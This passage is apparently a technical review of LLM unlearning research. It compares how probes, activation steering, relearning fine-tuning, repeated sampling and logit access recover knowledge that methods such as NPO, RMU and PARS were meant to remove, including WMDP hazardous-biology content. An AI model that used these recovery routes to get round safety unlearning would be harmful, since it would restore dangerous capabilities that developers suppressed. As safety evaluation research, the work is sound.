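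Patil and colleagues designed a new training objective that cut the success rate of the internal attacks from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's other knowledge. It also helped against attacks they had not designed it for. Their defense against text-only attacks, which used augmented training data, did not work.

### A trained decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues, who proved that a hidden state can contain information that the outputs don't reveal, also tested whether this happens in unlearned models. For each layer, they trained a copy of W as a probe to produce the forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states, keeping the rest of the model fixed. In LLaMA-2-7B, each probe has about 131 million weights. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested them on the other 20%.

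RMU did well in earlier tests, which used linear probes that chose among a few options. A generative probe is more demanding because it has to write out the answer. A model can fail every multiple-choice question while its hidden states still support a correct free-form answer.

On TOFU, the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B leaked more than its output did after almost every method tested. On WMDP's biology questions, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO had output scores near zero, but the probes still recovered substantial content from the hidden states. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, yet the generative probes recovered much more from its hidden states than from theirs.

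One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM (a variant of NPO designed to resist retraining) output 2004, 2000 and 2001 respectively. Probes at layer 28 gave 2005 for all three.

On MUSE, the unlearning methods did not fully suppress the information even at the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe verbatim leakage as near zero for every method, but their table gives 22.5 for GradDiff and 13.9 for SimNPO, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. With every method, the models could also still answer many questions about the articles they were meant to forget.

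### Revealing an answer or learning it

A probe trained on forget-set answers might learn the facts from those answers instead of revealing what the model still knows. Testing on held-out questions rules out simple memorization, but the probe could still learn an author's name or genre from one question and use it to answer another. The TOFU forget set has 20 authors with 20 questions each, so a random split would put about 16 questions per author in the training part. The probe could also learn the usual style of the answers, which makes a lucky match more likely. MUSE's held-out part has only 20 questions, so each one is worth 5 percentage points.

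The most informative control would be to train the same probe on a model that never saw the forget set. That probe's score would measure how much a probe can learn from the training questions alone, and only the excess over that score would count as surviving knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report this control, so their results show that leakage is likely but do not measure its size.

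Another solution is to read the hidden states with an existing model instead of training a probe. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) did this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, using three versions of a model: one trained on all the TOFU authors, one trained without the forget set, and one that had unlearned it. They ran the first version on a question and its answer, but replaced its hidden states at one layer, at the positions that predict the answer, with those of another version.

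Let Δₗ be the drop in the correct answer's log-probability when the states at layer l come from the never-trained model, and Δ′ₗ the drop when they come from the unlearned model. The depth score is

Depth = Σₗ Δₗeₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

where eₗ is Δ′ₗ/Δₗ, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The sum leaves out layers where Δₗ is 0.05 or less, because there the knowing model can still supply the fact itself. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the never-trained model. As a check, a model that had seen half of the forget set scored 0.496.

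An edit to W alone would have a depth score of exactly 0 if the model had a separate input matrix. Unlearning methods score higher. The table gives the depth scores of eight methods in Llama-3.2-1B, each at its best setting, which Lee, Kim and Jo chose without using this score.

| Method | What the training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitates the model's own logits after adjusting them away from the forgotten answers | 0.871 |
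| AltPO | Prefers plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Lowers the probability of the forgotten answers | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the forgotten answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states toward a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 0.515 |
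| IdkNLL | Trains the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |

A score cutoff of 0.77 best separated models that had been exposed to the forget set from models that had not, and only UNDIAL and AltPO passed it. Both define their training objective on the model's outputs, as NPO does, so training on outputs doesn't always produce shallow suppression. However, the score cannot distinguish clean erasure from general damage to the hidden states, because eₗ is capped at 1.

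Depth also varied within a single IdkNLL model, averaging 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other types. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, and that for names the training therefore changed only the output.

### Relearning and the PARS remedy

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and measure how much of the knowledge returns. The table shows MUSE results for LLaMA-2-7B from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who used 75 training steps. The verbatim score measures word overlap with the true continuation, and the question score measures whether the answer contains the right keywords. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed PARS, and SURE is another unlearning method.

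| Method | Verbatim, unlearned | Verbatim, after 75 steps | Questions, unlearned | Questions, after 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After relearning, GradDiff and SimNPO exceeded the original model's verbatim score, so the 75 steps must also have taught the models something. The forget set used for scoring contains the retraining texts, which would raise the scores further. As with probes, the proper control is to train a never-trained model on the same texts. Lee, Kim and Jo did this on TOFU, with one pass over the forget set. The unlearned models' answers improved far more than the never-trained model's, which is good evidence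 that much of the recovery comes from surviving knowledge.

PARS, short for Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression, trains a model against the probes themselves. It minimizes

L_forget + αL_retain − (β/k)L_probe

where L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and L_probe is the summed loss of the best probes at k chosen layers. A low probe loss means that the probes can reconstruct the forgotten text, so subtracting this loss pushes the model toward hidden states that they can't decode. For LLaMA-2-7B, Reisizadeh and colleagues probed layers 24, 26, 28 and 30.

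After relearning, PARS's verbatim score was 35% lower than SAM's, and its question score was 10% lower. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which don't match its table. The text also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the table shows a leakage score of 13.0, compared with 26.7 for the original model and 18.6 for NPO. After relearning on TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4. PARS therefore seems to be a moderate improvement, mainly on MUSE.

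PARS added about two hours of training on each benchmark and raised memory use by 15% on MUSE and 50% on TOFU. Its question score on the MUSE retain set was 41.7, compared with 55.2 for the original model. The other methods had a similar loss. PARS trains only against linear decoders at four layers, so a nonlinear probe or a probe at another layer might still recover the text.

### Where in the network the change happens

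Training can alter every layer of a model, but if training to change outputs acts mostly in the last layers, it resembles an output edit. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, using TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on facts about these authors, then trained each model to prefer "I don't know" when asked about 1% of them. When Qwen both learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on the forgotten English questions fell from 93 to about 3.

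Measured by cosine similarity, the unlearned model's hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction as before unlearning in the early and middle layers, and diverged mainly in the later ones. This measure can miss differences because it is high even for unrelated questions. A second analysis found that the states for Chinese questions had already separated by layer 10, so the earlier layers also changed somewhat.

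Xiang and colleagues then tried to reverse the suppression without retraining. They made a separate copy of the model unlearn a different group of authors and computed the average change in its hidden states at each layer. Subtracting this change from the first unlearned model's hidden states at three consecutive layers restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Subtracting random directions restored much less. The result is some of the clearest evidence of suppression without erasure, because the subtracted vectors came from questions about other authors and could not have supplied the missing answers. The percentages are upper limits, however, because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forgotten questions themselves.

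The layer where an answer takes shape also differs from question to question. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied one hidden state from a Llama-3.1-8B trained on the TOFU authors into a version not trained on the forget set. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens, many of them ordinary words predictable from the preceding ones. With the copied state, it predicted all of them. For many tokens, the copy already worked at an intermediate layer, and this layer varied widely. This is more informative than success at the last layer, where a copy would work almost trivially because only the normalization and W remain.

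This supports a division between forming an answer and reading it out. The later layers of a model that never learned a fact can still express it if they receive the right state. Editing those layers, or W, would therefore disrupt general-purpose computation and leave the part that recalls the fact unchanged.

Other work connects recoverability to the geometry of the hidden states. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) found that geometric measures taken after unlearning correlated with how well three kinds of attack recovered the knowledge. For two of the attacks, the correlation was concentrated in the later layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that resistance to relearning depends on the minor components of hidden states, which are the directions along which the hidden states vary least. These differ from the smallest singular directions of W, along which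 hidden states can vary a lot.

### Erasing at a chosen layer

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) restricted unlearning to a single layer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school exam questions in seven languages, then used RMU to remove the chemistry knowledge while keeping history and law. They ran the unlearning only in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

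| Layer edited, of 32 | Chemistry accuracy, average | History and law accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

Editing layer 30 left English chemistry accuracy unchanged at 86%. Editing layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but severely damaged performance in other languages, with German accuracy on history and law falling from 58% to 1%. Li and colleagues chose layer 9 because hidden states for the same question in different languages are most similar around that layer. The pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where editing the chosen layer still left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%.

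They conclude that layer 30 comes too late to erase knowledge. That is plausible, but the result shows only that RMU did not work there at the settings they used. Late edits can still change answers, even edits to W, which comes after layer 30.

The claim of true erasure at layer 9 is also uncertain. The model scored 12% on the English chemistry questions before any fine-tuning and 2% after unlearning. If unlearning had only removed what the model learned in fine-tuning, the score should have returned to about 12%. The main evidence from inside the model is that the logit lens no longer showed the correct answers. But RMU pushes hidden states away from their usual values, which could prevent the answers from being decoded with W even if the knowledge remained.

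Lee, Kim and Jo give an example of this error. IdkDPO training was meant to remove a model's knowledge that an author wrote historical fiction. A depth score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which indicates thorough erasure, but the score based on replacing hidden states was only 0.209. The two methods agreed only at the last layer. In a model that retained the fact, the remaining layers could still extract information from hidden states that W could not decode directly. Generative probes also recovered a great deal of information from RMU models, so the layer 9 result needs a test of that kind before it is treated as erasure.

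The TULIP method has a related weakness. For each forgotten token, Kim and colleagues use the logit lens to find the layer from which that token remains the top prediction, then train the hidden state there to be perpendicular to the token's row in W. In the toy model, the states (0.5, −2) and (−0.5, 2) are both perpendicular to the row for cup, but the model could still use one state when the answer is cup and the other when it isn't. TULIP's outputs resemble those of a model never trained on the forgotten material more closely than other methods' outputs do. When asked for the name of an invented geology author, TULIP gave the same wrong name as that model, while NPO gave the correct name without the space between first and last names. Kim and colleagues tested TULIP's robustness with reworded questions and with quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, but neither test checks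 whether the answer can be recovered from other directions in the hidden state.

*LOCUS*, a method from Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, applies the algebra of an output edit inside the network. The researchers pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap internal activations between them to find the parts of the model that matter most. In those parts, they find the directions that separate the two kinds of question, remove from these directions any overlap with ones that general skills need, and replace each weight matrix Wₗ with

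Wₗ(I − λQQᵀ)

where the columns of Q are the remaining directions and λ is the strength. Further training on a small share of the weights follows.

Suppression lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Eight directions captured about 76% of the variance between hazardous and harmless questions, so the capability was fairly compact. But the suppressed model still scored well above chance, keeping more than a third of its original margin. Steering and relearning also raised its accuracy again, though more slowly than with the other methods, which Das and Roy describe as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

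### Toxic components that tuning bypassed

Preference tuning can change behavior while barely changing the weights associated with it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to recognize toxic text from the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2 Medium. They searched the feed-forward layers for neurons whose output vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these vectors, when multiplied by W, raised the logits of insults and obscenities.

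Next, they tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The neurons for those vectors had become less active because many small changes elsewhere had moved the hidden states away from the regions that triggered them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic components without removing them.

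Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's hidden state lowered the toxicity score to 0.245, about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved, with similar perplexity. One fixed shift near the output can therefore reproduce most of the measured effect of tuning the whole model.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this explanation. They studied GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO, which reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it.

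This changes the account of how DPO works, but not the conclusion that little disappears, because the neurons' output vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after tuning. The single-direction edit was less reliable in the newer experiments, achieving 50 to 94% of DPO's reduction depending on the model. Neither study trained a probe to measure how much information about toxicity the tuned models' hidden states still held. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) has the stronger goal of erasing toxic representations, and compares its method with DPO, NPO and RMU on GPT-2 and Gemma 2B.

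### Who has to be stopped

How much surviving information matters depends on what an adversary can see.

Someone who sees only generated text can still ask the same question many times. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how often at least one of 64 sampled answers contained the forgotten information. For the original TOFU model, the figure was 84.3%. After unlearning, it ranged from 73.7% for PARS to 96.7% for RMU, so repeated sampling undid most of the apparent forgetting. A questioner may not know which of the 64 answers is right, and some would be right by luck, but the small difference from the original model is discouraging. Similarly, if an output edit lowers a forbidden answer's probability to 2%, the answer still appears at least once in 64 samples about 73% of the time.

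Rewording questions can also make it easier to tell an unlearned model from one never trained on the forgotten data. On one TOFU test, a lower p-value means the two models are easier to tell apart. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the p-value fell from 0.24 to 0.06 for NPO, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for TULIP.

Access to logits reveals more, since a suppressed answer may still rank second. If an edit to the unembedding matrix W shrinks some singular directions without deleting them, W still has rank d, so anyone who knows the edited matrix and sees a complete, precise set of logits can solve for the final hidden state exactly. Deleting a direction does hide the state's component along it, although correlated information may remain in other directions. Rounded logits, or only the top few, would reveal less.

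Logits also allow membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in the training data from the probability the model assigns it. On the measure that Reisizadeh and colleagues used, a lower score suggests less memorization. PARS scored −104.6 on TOFU, while the original model scored −1.8 and the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3. They present this as a success, but a model never trained on a text would not be expected to assign it such a low probability, so an extremely low score could itself identify the forgotten data. For this reason, Lee, Kim and Jo penalize differences in both directions from a model never trained on that data. UNDIAL, which had the best depth score, scored only 0.091 out of 1 on their combined membership test, so removing a fact from the hidden states does not guarantee that the logits will no longer reveal it was in the training data.

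Someone with the weights can use every method described so far, including probes, steering and relearning. An output edit offers almost no protection against them because they can undo or bypass it. The best unlearning methods make recovery slower and less complete, but none of those tested here has been shown to prevent recovery by someone with the weights and some relevant training data.

### When suppression is enough

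For many suppressed behaviors, nobody needs protection from the information that remains. A developer who stops a model from refusing harmless requests or calling a tool for simple arithmetic wants to improve its answers, not to hide information. A user who restored the old behavior would mostly inconvenience themselves.

Erasure could make these problems worse. A model that should refuse fewer harmless requests still has to distinguish them from dangerous ones, and one that should call fewer tools still has to distinguish necessary calls from unnecessary ones. HeadEdit already makes models skip some necessary tool calls, and removing the underlying information would leave them with even less basis for the distinction. A suppressive edit is also easier to switch off if it does harm.

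*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, similarly distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress it. It suggests that data protection law, such as the European right to erasure, may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression at the output. Suppressing harmful knowledge this way is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers, provided the filter still works when users reword their requests or sample repeatedly. It fails once the company publishes the weights. A method's aim also doesn't reliably predict its result. The survey classes gradient ascent and NPO as removal methods, but notes growing evidence that such methods often behave like suppression.

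For refusals and tool use, the edited model's behavior is what matters, so a probe that still detects the old tendency in the hidden states is no reason to reject the edit.
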